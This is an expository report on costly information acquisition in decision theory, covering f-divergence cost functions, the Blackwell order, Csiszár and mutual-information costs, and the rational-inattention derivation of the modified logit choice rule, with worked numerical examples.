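# Costly information acquisition with f-divergence costs: how a signal is priced and how the price shapes the optimal experiment

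## Choosing what to learn before acting

Costly information acquisition, a subject in decision theory and economics, concerns people who can learn more before they act but must spend money, time or effort to do so. A buyer can read the small print before signing, and a firm can survey its customers before launching a product. Both must first decide what to learn. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, describe this decision as a choice of how many questions to ask and of what type.

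In traditional models, the decision maker chooses among information sources that differ in only one or two parameters, such as the precision of a measurement. More recent models let her design the source freely, including which errors it contains and how often they occur, limited only by its cost. Most of this work follows Christopher Sims's 2003 theory of rational inattention, which sets the cost by a single formula, mutual information. *Modeling information acquisition* (Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto, 2026) extends this to a family of costs built from f-divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution lies from another. The family includes mutual information and many costs that lead to different behaviour.

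### A risky action and a safe one

Exactly one of a finite list of states is true. The decision maker does not know which, and her *prior* π assigns probability π(θ) to each state θ. She will take one action from a finite list, and action a gives her utility a(θ) if the state is θ.

Take two states, good and bad, each with prior probability 1/2, and two actions:

| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
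| Risky action | 1 | −0.8 |
| Safe action | 0 | 0 |

If she learns nothing, she takes the risky action, because its expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0.1 is slightly higher than that of the safe one. If she could learn the state for certain, she would take the risky action in the good state and the safe one in the bad state, for an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Perfect knowledge therefore adds 0.4 to her expected payoff, which is the most any source of information can add.

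### Experiments and posteriors

Most sources fall between these extremes. An *experiment* consists of a set of possible signals and, for each state, a probability distribution over those signals. *Experimental Cost of Information* (Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2021) applies the term to a buyer who reads a long contract or hires a consultant. With finitely many states and signals, an experiment can be written as a table of these probabilities. Suppose the decision maker can run a *balanced test*, which gives the right answer three times out of four in either state.

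| Signal | Probability in the good state | Probability in the bad state | Overall probability | Posterior probability of the good state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Fail | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The middle two columns of probabilities define the experiment, and each sums to one. The last column holds the *posteriors*, her beliefs after each signal, which come from Bayes' rule. Multiply the prior probability of a state by the probability of the signal in that state, then divide by the overall probability of the signal:

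p(θ | s) = π(θ) P(s | θ) / Σ_θ′ π(θ′) P(s | θ′).

After a pass, she assigns probability 3/4 to the good state, and the risky action is worth 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.55. After a fail, it is worth 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.8 = −0.35, so she takes the safe action. Each signal occurs half the time, so the balanced test gives her 0.275 on average.

The gain over 0.1 arises only because the signal sometimes changes what she does. Her break-even belief, the probability of the good state at which the risky action is worth zero, is 4/9. If a test were right only 55 percent of the time, her belief in the good state after a fail would be 0.45, still just above 4/9. She would take the risk whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing to her even though it moves her beliefs.

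With equal priors, the posteriors repeat the entries of the table, which hides the role of the prior. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a medical example where the prior matters a great deal. One person in a hundred has a condition, and a test comes back positive for 95 percent of those who have it and 5 percent of those who do not. A positive result is 19 times as likely with the condition as without it, yet the posterior probability of having the condition after a positive result is only about 16 percent, because healthy people far outnumber those with the condition.

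In every experiment, the posteriors average to the prior when each is weighted by how often it occurs. In the same example, about 5.9 percent of people test positive and have a posterior of 16.1 percent, while the other 94.1 percent have a posterior of about 0.05 percent. The weighted average is 1 percent, which is the prior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior on θ times the overall probability of signal s equals π(θ) P(s | θ). Summing over all signals leaves π(θ), because the P(s | θ) terms sum to one. Liang's intuition is that someone who expects to change her mind in a particular direction after seeing more evidence should ask why she has not done so already.

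In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) call a distribution of posteriors *Bayes plausible* if it averages to the prior. They show that Bayesian updating imposes no other restriction, so some experiment will produce any finite set of posteriors whose weighted average is the prior. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a signal in a given state is the desired posterior of that state times the desired overall probability of the signal, divided by the state's prior. Suppose the decision maker with the risky and safe actions wants to end with a belief of 2/3 in the good state three-quarters of the time and 0 the rest of the time. These beliefs average to 1/2, her prior. The experiment that produces them, which we call the lenient test, is one that a good state always passes and a bad state passes half the time. A fail proves that the state is bad, a pass raises her belief in the good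 state only to 2/3, and her expected payoff is 0.3.

### When one experiment is better than another

The lenient test earns more than the balanced test here, 0.3 against 0.275. The *Blackwell order*, named after the statistician David Blackwell, sets a stricter standard for calling one experiment more informative than another. One experiment dominates another if adding noise to the first reproduces the second. Adding noise means replacing each signal with a random new one, with probabilities that depend on the original signal but not on the state. In Liang's example, two independent draws of the balanced test dominate one, because ignoring the second draw is equivalent to seeing only one.

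Blackwell's theorem links this mechanical definition to usefulness. One experiment dominates another exactly when it allows at least as high an expected payoff for every prior and every decision problem, that is, every list of actions and payoffs. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) proves the easy direction in a few lines. Whoever has the cleaner experiment can add the noise herself and then copy what the owner of the noisier one would have done, so she can never do worse. Conversely, if one experiment is at least as useful as another in every problem, then the other is a noisy version of it.

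That half took longer to prove. Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman had proposed comparing experiments by usefulness. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) could derive the noise relation from that comparison only for two states, and he wrote that it was not known whether the result held in general. Sherman and Stein proved it the same year for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

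*Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) includes an equivalent condition on posteriors in its review of the theorem, which is that the dominating experiment spreads beliefs further apart. With two draws of the balanced test, the single-draw posterior of 3/4 splits into 9/10 if the second draw agrees, which happens with probability 5/8, and 1/2 if it does not. These average back to 3/4. If the decision maker assigns probability q to the good state, their best payoff is the larger of 0 and 1.8q − 0.8. This payoff is flat up to q = 4/9 and rises in a straight line after it, so it is convex, and splitting a belief into two that average back to it cannot lower the average payoff.

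Here the second draw raises her expected payoff from 0.275 to about 0.294. In other problems it adds nothing. In Liang's example, someone earns 1 for naming the true state and 0 otherwise. She is right three times in four whether she takes one draw or two, because two conflicting draws leave her guessing.

Many pairs of experiments cannot be ranked. The balanced and lenient tests are one such pair. Only the balanced test can raise the belief in the good state to 3/4, and only the lenient test can rule the good state out. Which test is more valuable depends on the loss from the risky action in the bad state. The figures below are expected payoffs, before any cost, when that loss is 0.8 and when it is 2.5.

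| Loss in the bad state | No information | Balanced test | Lenient test | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the larger loss, she takes the risk only if her belief is above 5/7, and a pass on the lenient test does not raise it that high.

An experiment that reveals the state is at the top of the order and dominates every other, because anyone who knows the state can simulate any signal. An experiment with the same signal probabilities in every state is uninformative, so it is at the bottom and every other experiment dominates it.

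### The objective, and signals as recommendations

The decision maker chooses two things: an experiment P, and a strategy σ that gives the probability σ(a | s) of taking action a after signal s. She maximises expected payoff minus the cost of the experiment:

Σ_θ π(θ) Σ_s P(s | θ) Σ_a σ(a | s) a(θ) − C(P, π).

The cost C is in the same units as the payoffs, and an experiment with infinite cost is infeasible. Bloedel and colleagues allow C to depend on the prior as well as on the experiment, largely to include mutual information. Researchers disagree about whether C should depend on the prior. Denti and colleagues trace costs that depend on the experiment alone to Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory, and costs that depend on the resulting beliefs to Sims. They grant that the difference is negligible for a single person with a fixed prior.

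As it stands the problem looks unwieldy, since she may use any set of signals she likes. A standard argument cuts it down. For any experiment and strategy, work out the probability that she ends up taking each action in each state:

P(a | θ) = Σ_s P(s | θ) σ(a | s).

This new table is a *choice rule*, an experiment whose signals are recommended actions. If she follows the recommendations, she gets the same expected payoff as before. The choice rule is the old experiment with noise added through σ, so the old experiment dominates it. As long as a dominated experiment never costs more, the choice rule costs no more than the old experiment. Every choice rule is also an experiment she could have picked. She can therefore search over choice rules alone, and the best one gives her the same net payoff as the best combination of experiment and strategy.

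Two draws of the balanced test have four possible outcomes, and the decision maker takes the risk after all of them except two fails. She needs only a recommendation on whether to take the risk. The two draws lead her to take it with probability 15/16 in the good state and 7/16 in the bad one. Money spent on distinguishing two passes from a mixed result would be wasted. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same reduction for persuasion, where one person designs the experiment and another acts on it.

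### Why the cost function decides the predictions

If information is free, full revelation is optimal for any prior and payoffs, by Blackwell's theorem, because it dominates every other experiment. It need not be the only optimal experiment, since there is no gain from telling apart two states that call for the same action. The decision maker would never take the risky action in the bad state, whether the mistake lowered her payoff by 0.8 or 0.008. How often she errs, in which direction, and how her errors respond to the stakes all depend on the cost C assigns to the information needed to avoid them.

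Three general principles are standard, but they do not determine C. A dominated experiment costs no more than the one that dominates it, an uninformative experiment costs nothing, and mixing two experiments in the same fixed proportions in every state costs no more than the same mixture of their costs. Bloedel and colleagues show that all their costs satisfy these conditions. They also cite earlier work by Caplin and Dean, and by De Oliveira and co-authors, showing that no choice data could refute the conditions. A modeller therefore loses nothing by assuming them, but they also rule out no behaviour that some other cost could explain.

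Neither test dominates the other, so the first condition does not determine which costs more. Between the two, the decision maker prefers the lenient test if it costs less than 0.025 more than the balanced one, and the balanced test if the difference is larger. Determining which test the decision maker prefers therefore requires a specific formula for the cost.

In the example a choice rule comes down to two numbers, the probability g of taking the risky action in the good state and the probability b of taking it in the bad state. Before costs it earns 0.5g − 0.4b. Setting g = b = 1 gives the payoff of 0.1 without information, and g = 1 with b = 0 gives the 0.5 of full revelation. Write I(g, b) for the cost of the choice rule in its basic units, and let a *cost scale* κ multiply it, with κ = 2. The decision maker then maximises

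0.5g − 0.4b − 2 I(g, b).

She can get 0.1 by taking the risk without information, and even perfect information adds only 0.4, so she will reject any experiment for which I is above 0.2.

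## How a divergence becomes the cost of a signal

The decision maker learns from the balanced test only because a pass is more likely in good states than in bad ones. One way to price an experiment is therefore to measure how much its signal distribution differs across states.

### The gap between two distributions

Let Q and m be two probability distributions over the same signals. The ratio Q(s)/m(s) is above 1 where signal s is more likely under Q, and below 1 where it is more likely under m. An *f-divergence* applies a convex function φ to each ratio and averages the results, using m for the weights:

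D_φ(Q ‖ m) = Σ_s m(s) φ(Q(s)/m(s)).

The convex function φ is the *generator*, and φ(1) must be 0. If Q and m coincide, every ratio Q(s)/m(s) is 1 and the divergence is zero. The divergence is never negative, because the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The ratios average to 1 under m, since Σ_s m(s) × Q(s)/m(s) is the sum of Q, so the divergence is at least φ(1) = 0.

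Imre Csiszár introduced f-divergences in 1963, and Ali and Silvey proposed them independently in 1966. Four generators matter most here. All logarithms are natural.

| Divergence | p | Generator φ(t) | D_φ(Q ‖ m) | φ(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 2 | (t − 1)²/2 | ½ Σ (Q − m)²/m | 1/2 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 1 | t log t − t + 1 | Σ Q log(Q/m) | 1 |
| Hellinger | 1/2 | 2(√t − 1)² | 2 Σ (√Q − √m)² | 2 |
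| Reverse Kullback–Leibler | 0 | t − 1 − log t | Σ m log(m/Q) | infinite |

All four belong to one family, indexed by a power parameter p, with generator (t^p − pt + p − 1)/(p(p − 1)). The cases p = 1 and p = 0 are limits of this formula.

In the good state, the balanced test has distribution Q = (3/4, 1/4). If m is a fair coin, (1/2, 1/2), the ratios Q/m are 1.5 and 0.5. Under chi-squared, both ratios contribute equally and the divergence is 0.125. Under Kullback–Leibler, φ(1.5) is 0.108 and φ(0.5) is 0.153, so the divergence is their average, 0.131.

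The generators in the table are never negative and are scaled so that φ''(1) = 1. Many texts write the Kullback–Leibler generator as t log t, which can be negative but gives the same divergence as the longer version in the table. This is because the ratios average to 1, so adding a multiple of t − 1 to φ leaves the divergence unchanged. The scaling makes each generator close to (t − 1)²/2 when t is close to 1, so distributions that barely differ are about equally far apart under all four. For example, the test from the previous section that is right 55 percent of the time lies 0.0050 from a fair coin under every generator. The four divergences can differ substantially when some signal is much more or much less likely under Q than under m. The last column shows the extreme case, a signal that m allows and Q rules out.

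### One distribution for each state

An experiment has one signal distribution for each state, so comparing two distributions is not enough when there are more than two states. Williamson and Cranko (2024), in *Information Processing Equalities and the Information–Risk Bridge*, list the ways statisticians have compared more than two. Sgarro (1981) averaged the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs of distributions. Sibson's "information radius" (1969) measures how far each distribution lies from their average. In the 1970s, Györfi and Nemetz applied a single convex function to all the distributions at once.

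Bloedel and colleagues combine the last two ideas. Their generator f takes a list of ratios, one per state, and a single reference distribution m supplies every denominator:

D_f(P ‖ m) = Σ_s m(s) f(P(s | θ₁)/m(s), …, P(s | θₙ)/m(s)).

Again f is convex and non-negative, and it is zero when all the ratios are 1. The *f-information* of the experiment is the smallest value this can take,

I_f(P) = min over m of D_f(P ‖ m),

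and the *f-mean* is the reference distribution that attains it.

Bloedel and colleagues compare this with the mean and variance of a list of numbers. The mean is the number that minimizes the average squared distance to the list, and the variance is that minimum average. Here distributions replace the numbers, and a divergence replaces the squared distance. An experiment costs more when its distributions are more scattered around their f-mean.

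The simplest way to build f is to apply one generator φ in every state and weight the results by the prior. The cost becomes

I(P) = min over m of Σ_θ π(θ) D_φ(P(· | θ) ‖ m).

This is *Csiszár information*, after Csiszár's *A Class of Measures of Informativity of Observation Channels* (1972). Most of the numbers below use it. The prior enters only through the weights. With the Kullback–Leibler generator, the formula gives mutual information. The general f is more flexible because it can treat the ratios in different states jointly. One choice of f reproduces the posterior-separable costs, which depend only on the beliefs an experiment produces.

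Csiszár called his measures "informativity" and kept the word "information" for Shannon's, a distinction that Williamson and Cranko mention but do not follow. Coding theorems give Shannon's measure a concrete meaning, roughly how much data a noisy channel can carry reliably, and Csiszár thought the measure beyond challenge within their scope. But he saw no reason to believe that it is always the most suitable measure of how informative a statistical experiment is. A decision maker who reads a contract before signing is not sending messages through a channel, so the coding theorems give no direct reason to price her reading by mutual information.

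He also defined a version that needs no prior, the *f-radius*. It is the smallest *r* for which some single reference distribution lies within distance *r* of every state's distribution, so it depends on the farthest state rather than on an average over states. He proved that the f-radius equals the highest cost the experiment can have under any prior. For the lenient test, the Kullback–Leibler radius is 0.223. The cost equals this when the good state has prior probability 0.6, and it is 0.216 at equal priors.

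### Where the f-mean lies

For Kullback–Leibler the f-mean is the ordinary average of the signal distributions, weighted by the prior. Write P_π for this average, which is also the overall distribution of signals. Csiszár derives the result from an identity of Flemming Topsøe's:

Σ_θ π(θ) D_KL(P(· | θ) ‖ m) = Σ_θ π(θ) D_KL(P(· | θ) ‖ P_π) + D_KL(P_π ‖ m).

Only the last term depends on m, and it is zero when m = P_π. The average squared distance from y splits in the same way, into the variance plus the squared gap between y and the mean.

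Other generators lack this identity, and their f-means generally lie elsewhere. In the power family the solution is still explicit. The weight on each signal is proportional to a *power mean* of its probabilities across states,

m(s) ∝ (Σ_θ π(θ) P(s | θ)^p)^(1/p),

rescaled so that the weights sum to one. Csiszár worked this out for p between 0 and 1 and remarked that similar formulas hold outside that range. Ui (2026), in *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs*, writes out the whole family together with its costs. If Z is the sum of the power means before rescaling, the cost is (Z^p − 1)/(p(p − 1)), except at p = 1, where it is mutual information, and at p = 0, where it is −log Z. Chi-squared uses the root mean square, which leans towards the larger probabilities. Reverse Kullback–Leibler uses the geometric mean, which is zero as soon as one state rules the signal out.

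### Why the reference has to move

Fixing the reference, say at a fair coin, would avoid the minimisation, but a useless test could then cost as much as a perfect one. A test that everything passes has signal distribution (1, 0) in both states, so it reveals nothing. Its ratios to the fair coin are 2 and 0, which give a chi-squared divergence of 0.5 in each state. A test that always passes good states and always fails bad ones has distributions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each of which also has a divergence of 0.5 from the coin.

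The balanced test would cost 0.125, a quarter as much as the useless test it dominates. A fixed reference measures the cost of departing from a default pattern of signals, which might serve as a model of habit but cannot be a cost of information. If the reference can vary, it becomes (1, 0) for the useless test and the cost falls to zero. Every uninformative experiment also costs zero, because m can then equal the signal distribution that all states share.

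Always using the average P_π as the reference, instead of minimising over references, would also give uninformative experiments zero cost. The resulting cost is the same as the minimised one under Kullback–Leibler and higher under most other generators. It is also posterior-separable, because the ratio P(s | θ)/P_π(s) is the posterior probability of θ divided by its prior. Most of the new behaviour in Csiszár information comes from letting the f-mean differ from the average.

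### Noise never raises the cost

The previous section relied on the fact that an experiment never costs more than one that dominates it. Csiszár proved this for his family, and Bloedel and colleagues prove it for every f.

Suppose noise turns signal s into signal s′ with probability K(s′ | s), whatever the state. Apply the same noise to the reference m and call the result m′. After the noise, the ratio for state θ at signal s′ is

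P′(s′ | θ)/m′(s′) = Σ_s w(s) P(s | θ)/m(s), where w(s) = K(s′ | s) m(s)/m′(s′).

The weights w(s) sum to one and are the same for every state, so the new list of ratios is an average of the old lists. Because f is convex, its value at the average is at most the average of its values. Multiply by m′(s′), add up over the new signals, and the result is

D_f(P′ ‖ m′) ≤ D_f(P ‖ m).

This is the *data-processing inequality*. Let m be the f-mean of the original experiment, so that the right-hand side is the original cost. The left-hand side is the divergence of the noisy experiment from one possible reference, m′, and the best reference for the noisy experiment gives a divergence no larger than this. Hence I_f(P′) ≤ D_f(P′ ‖ m′) ≤ I_f(P).

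Noise that loses no information leaves a signal's cost unchanged. For example, swapping the labels "pass" and "fail" can be undone by swapping them back, so each version of the signal dominates the other and neither can cost more.

Convexity follows in much the same way. We mix experiments P and P′ in proportions t and 1 − t in every state, and use the same mixture of their f-means as the reference. Each ratio in the mixture is then an average of one ratio from P and one from P′, with weights that do not depend on the state. The divergence of the mixture from this reference is therefore at most t I_f(P) + (1 − t) I_f(P′), and the f-information of the mixture is no higher. For example, if a coin toss decides whether the decision maker gets a result from the balanced test or the lenient one, and she is not told which test was used, the mixture costs 0.142 under Kullback–Leibler, while the two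 tests cost 0.173 on average.

Another way to see why divergences shrink under noise is to write them as earnings from bets. A convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent lines, and each line can be treated as a bet that pays its slope if the signal came from Q and its intercept if it came from m. Someone who thinks the two sources equally likely, sees one signal and then picks the bet with the highest expected payoff earns D_φ(Q ‖ m)/2 on average. By Blackwell's theorem, noise cannot raise those earnings. van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, treats the inequality for f-divergences as an instance of the more general fact that noise leaves fewer strategies to choose from. Williamson and Cranko prove an exact correspondence between measures of information of this kind and decision problems, so choosing such a measure amounts to choosing a loss function. They take this as support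 for DeGroot's 1962 argument that no useful notion of information can ignore what the information is for.

### A cost that noise can raise

A cost function can easily fail to respect the Blackwell order. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, started with models of choice. In an *additive random utility model*, a person adds a random shock to the value of each option and takes the option with the highest total. Mutual information costs were known to produce logit choice probabilities, which correspond to one particular distribution of shocks. Fosgerau and colleagues wanted costs that would produce any additive random utility model, including the probit and nested logit models common in empirical work.

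Fosgerau and colleagues replaced Shannon's entropy with a generalised entropy, Ω(q) = −Σ_i q_i log S_i(q), where q lists the probabilities of the options. The cost is Ω at the average choice probabilities minus the average of Ω across states. If S_i(q) = q_i, this cost is mutual information. Otherwise, the probability of one option can enter the term for another, and they interpreted these cross-effects as information spilling over between options that share features. Later papers call this cost a *Bregman information cost*.

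The cross-effects make the cost depend on what the signals are called. Cheng and Kim (2024), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Costs*, examine the nested logit case, which sorts signals into groups, or nests. The cost there is a weighted average of two mutual informations, one between the state and the exact signal, the other between the state and the nest. Give each a weight of one half, and suppose that signals A1 and A2 belong to nest A while signal B has a nest to itself. With two equally likely states, the costs are:

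| Signals in the good state | Signals in the bad state | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2 | 0.347 |
| A1 | B | 0.693 |
| A1 | B four times in five, otherwise A1 | 0.423 |

The first two experiments both reveal the state, yet the second costs twice as much. The third is a noisy version of the first: each A2 becomes B with probability 0.8 and A1 with probability 0.2. It is strictly less informative than the first, since A1 no longer proves that the state is good, but it costs more. Cheng and Kim show that the cost can rise even when the added noise is arbitrarily small.

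To act on A1 and B, a decision maker who could choose her experiment freely would use the first one, at a cost of 0.347, and treat every A2 as a B. The shortcut of searching over choice rules alone would then give the wrong answer. Bloedel and colleagues conclude that these costs do not, in general, describe information acquisition. The costs can still describe the effort of choosing, where it may well matter which option a person picks and which others resemble it. The equivalence with random utility that Fosgerau and colleagues prove does not depend on the Blackwell order. Cheng and Kim point out that costs built from f-divergences avoid the problem, because the data-processing inequality guarantees that noise cannot raise them.

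### Two experiments priced

If two states are equally likely and a test is right with probability 0.8 in either, its signal distributions are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Swapping the signals only swaps the states, so any reference and its mirror image give the same cost. The cost is convex in the reference, so it is no higher at their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), which is therefore the f-mean for every generator. The ratios of the signal probabilities to this reference are 1.6 and 0.4 in one state, and 0.4 and 1.6 in the other. The cost is 0.6²/2 = 0.18 under chi-squared and 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or 0.193, under Kullback–Leibler.

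The lenient test has no such symmetry. Its pass and fail probabilities are (1, 0) in the good state and (0.5, 0.5) in the bad state, which average to (0.75, 0.25). For Kullback–Leibler, this average is the f-mean. The divergence from it is log(1/0.75) = 0.288 in the good state and 0.5 log(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.25) = 0.144 in the bad state, so the cost is their average, 0.216.

For chi-squared, multiply out the squares. The quantity to minimise is

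½ (A(pass)/m(pass) + A(fail)/m(fail) − 1),

where A(s) is the average squared probability of the signal: (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625 for a pass and (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125 for a fail. At the best reference, shifting a little weight from one signal to the other must make no difference, which requires A(s)/m(s)² to be the same for both. The weights are therefore proportional to the square roots, 0.791 and 0.354. Dividing by their sum, 1.144, gives an f-mean of about (0.691, 0.309), and the cost is (1.144² − 1)/2, or about 0.155.

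Using the average as the reference m would have given a cost of 0.167. A fail is then twice as likely in the bad state as under m, and the squared penalty on a ratio of 2 is large. Raising m's weight on "fail" to 0.309 lowers the ratio to 1.62. It also moves m further from the good state, which never fails, and at 0.309 the two effects balance.

The same formulas give the costs of the other tests discussed so far. The last row is the medical test for a condition that one person in a hundred has; in the other rows, the states are equally likely.

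| Experiment | Chi-squared | Kullback–Leibler | Hellinger | Reverse Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test (right 3 times in 4) | 0.125 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.144 |
| Right 4 times in 5 | 0.180 | 0.193 | 0.205 | 0.223 |
| Lenient test | 0.155 | 0.216 | 0.304 | 0.347 |
| Full revelation | 0.500 | 0.693 | 1.172 | infinite |
| Medical test | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.026 |

The choice of generator hardly affects the cost of the balanced test. For the lenient test, the highest cost across the divergences is more than double the lowest, because a fail is impossible in the good state and the penalty φ(0) for an impossible signal rises from 1/2 under chi-squared to infinity under reverse Kullback–Leibler. The lenient test's cost under reverse Kullback–Leibler is finite only because its f-mean puts no weight on "fail". Under full revelation, no signal can occur in both states, and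 Ui shows that the cost is then infinite.

The medical test reverses the order of the costs. Chi-squared gives the lowest cost in every other row, but here it gives about twice the cost of Kullback–Leibler. This is because a positive result has probability 0.95 among the sick and about 0.06 overall, and a squared penalty grows much faster than t log t when ratios are that large.

At the previous section's cost scale of κ = 2, neither the balanced nor the lenient test is worth buying under any of these divergences. The highest net payoff from either test is 0.025, from the balanced test under chi-squared, while she gets 0.1 by taking the risk uninformed. At κ = 0.5, both tests beat having no information under chi-squared and under Kullback–Leibler, but which test is better depends on the divergence. Under chi-squared, she should buy the lenient test, which nets 0.223 compared with 0.213 for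 the balanced test. Under Kullback–Leibler, she should buy the balanced test, which nets 0.210 compared with 0.192 for the lenient one.

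## The Kullback–Leibler cost and logit choice

The decision maker can design any test she likes, not just the balanced or the lenient one. Under the Kullback–Leibler cost, the best design has an almost explicit formula. It is a version of logit, the standard model in applied work on choices among a few options. Economists adopted this cost long before they took up the rest of Csiszár's family, for reasons that had little to do with logit.

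### Sims and the limits of attention

Christopher Sims wanted to explain why people and firms react slowly to news. Macroeconomists had explained this inertia with menu costs, adjustment costs and delays. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, objects that these devices fit the data only with elaborate assumptions that are hard to connect to observation or intuition. He starts from the fact that most people come across far more relevant information every day than they act on. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled this limit on attention as a communication channel with finite capacity, and showed that the limit can act much like an adjustment cost.

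Capacity here is meant in Claude Shannon's sense, from the theory of communication. Shannon measured the uncertainty in a belief p by its *entropy*, −Σ p(θ) log p(θ), which is zero when the state is certain and log M when M states are equally likely. Mutual information is the average amount by which a signal lowers entropy. Before the balanced test, the entropy of the decision maker's belief is log 2, or 0.693. After either result it is 0.562, and the difference, 0.131, is the test's Kullback–Leibler cost.

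Sims imposed a hard limit on mutual information, while most later work uses a constant price κ per unit. Matějka and McKay point out that the two versions give the same pattern of choices across states in any one problem, with κ replaced by the shadow price of capacity. They differ when the stakes change, because a decision maker facing a constant unit price can acquire more information when more is at stake.

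If the decision maker learns by asking yes-or-no questions of her own choosing, each at the same fixed cost, coding theory shows that her expected cost is proportional to mutual information. One question with equally likely answers provides log 2 of mutual information, so the balanced test amounts to about 0.19 of a question. A fraction of a question makes sense only as an average over many similar decisions whose questions are designed jointly. This is one reason to trust the measure more for routine decisions than for one-off ones. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in their review *Rational Inattention*, conjecture that the theory of rational inattention as a whole works best for repeated decisions with plentiful information.

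Shannon also derived entropy from axioms. The distinctive one requires that learning the state all at once count as the same amount of information as learning first which group of states contains it and then which state in the group it is. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that this assumes a source that can reveal only the group, which may not exist. Sims put little weight on the axioms. He thought mutual information had spread because it turned out to be exactly the right concept for physical communication channels.

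Sims meant his measure for information that is freely available but takes effort to absorb, and he was clear that it does not apply to the cost of obtaining information. A drug company's chief executive might order a clinical trial, commission a focus group to choose between two packages, or step outside to see whether it is raining. If the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, each of these yields one bit of information, but their costs differ widely. Many later applications, including the buyer and the firm at the start of this report, mix the cost of obtaining information with the cost of absorbing it.

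Maćkowiak and colleagues defend entropy as a benchmark, much like the Cobb–Douglas production function, and list tractability first among their reasons. Bloedel and colleagues also think tractability is probably the main reason the cost is so common in applications.

### From entropy to a common reference

The tractability comes from writing mutual information as a divergence. Because posteriors average to the prior, the expected fall in entropy equals

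Σ_s P_π(s) Σ_θ p(θ | s) log(p(θ | s)/π(θ)),

where P_π(s) is again the overall probability of signal s. By Bayes' rule, p(θ | s)/π(θ) equals P(s | θ)/P_π(s), and P_π(s) p(θ | s) equals π(θ) P(s | θ). Substituting both gives

Σ_θ π(θ) Σ_s P(s | θ) log(P(s | θ)/P_π(s)),

the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the state-by-state distributions from their own average. By Topsøe's identity, no other common reference gives an average this small, so mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler case of Csiszár information.

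### Deriving the modified logit rule

The decision maker can restrict herself to choice rules, so her signals are now actions. She maximises

Σ_θ π(θ) Σ_a P(a | θ) a(θ) − κ min over m of Σ_θ π(θ) D_KL(P(· | θ) ‖ m).

Subtracting a minimum is the same as adding the maximum of the negative, so we can treat her as maximising over both P and m, in either order. Matějka and McKay worked with P alone and used Lagrange multipliers, but it is easier to fix m and choose P first, as Ui does.

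With m fixed, the states no longer interact. In state θ she picks probabilities p(a) to maximise

Σ_a p(a) a(θ) − κ Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/m(a)).

She would like to put all the weight on the action with the highest payoff, but moving away from m is costly. Let

Z(θ) = Σ_a m(a) e^(a(θ)/κ) and L(a | θ) = m(a) e^(a(θ)/κ)/Z(θ).

L is a probability distribution over actions, because Z(θ) is the sum of the numerators. Replacing a(θ) by κ log(L(a | θ) Z(θ)/m(a)) turns her objective in state θ into

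κ log Z(θ) − κ D_KL(p ‖ L(· | θ)).

Her choice of p affects only the divergence, which is zero when p = L and positive otherwise. The best response to a given m is therefore

P(a | θ) = m(a) e^(a(θ)/κ) / Σ_b m(b) e^(b(θ)/κ),

and it earns her κ log Z(θ) in that state.

It remains to choose m, by maximising

κ Σ_θ π(θ) log Σ_a m(a) e^(a(θ)/κ).

With ten actions and a hundred states, she now has ten probabilities to find instead of a thousand. At the optimum, m must also be the best reference for the choice rule it produces, so m(a) is the overall probability of action a. The resulting choice rule is the *modified logit rule* of Matějka and McKay. They acknowledge that Michael Woodford, in an unfinished 2008 paper, had noticed the connection with logit for choices between two actions.

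Choice follows ordinary logit when every m(a) is the same. This happens when the actions are interchangeable under the prior, meaning that swapping their names leaves her beliefs about payoffs unchanged. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the example of an employer who can hire an applicant or settle for a known fallback. If the applicant is equally likely to be better or worse than the fallback by any given amount, the employer hires half the time overall, and the probability of hiring follows a standard logit curve in the applicant's quality. The employer rarely rejects an outstanding applicant or hires a terrible one, and makes most mistakes when the applicant and the fallback are close in quality, where a mistake does the least harm.

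In other cases, m shifts the curve. Since m(a) e^(a(θ)/κ) equals e^((a(θ) + κ log m(a))/κ), the decision maker chooses as though κ log m(a) were added to the payoff of action a in every state. These shifts depend on her prior, on the other actions and on κ, so an analyst cannot carry them from one problem to another.

### Which actions she considers

There is usually no closed formula for m, and at the optimum some of its entries may be zero. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for which ones. For each action, compute

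W(a) = Σ_θ π(θ) e^(a(θ)/κ)/Z(θ).

A reference m is optimal exactly when W(a) = 1 for every action with m(a) > 0 and W(a) ≤ 1 for every other action. The actions with positive probability form her *consideration set*.

To see why, we can move a small amount ε of probability towards action a, taking it from all the actions in proportion to their current weights. This changes the objective by about εκ(W(a) − 1). If W(a) is above 1, the move raises the objective, and if W(a) is below 1 while m(a) is positive, the reverse move does. The objective is concave in m, so a point that no small move can improve is a global maximum. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, reaches the same interpretation using optimal transport and extends the condition to infinite sets of actions.

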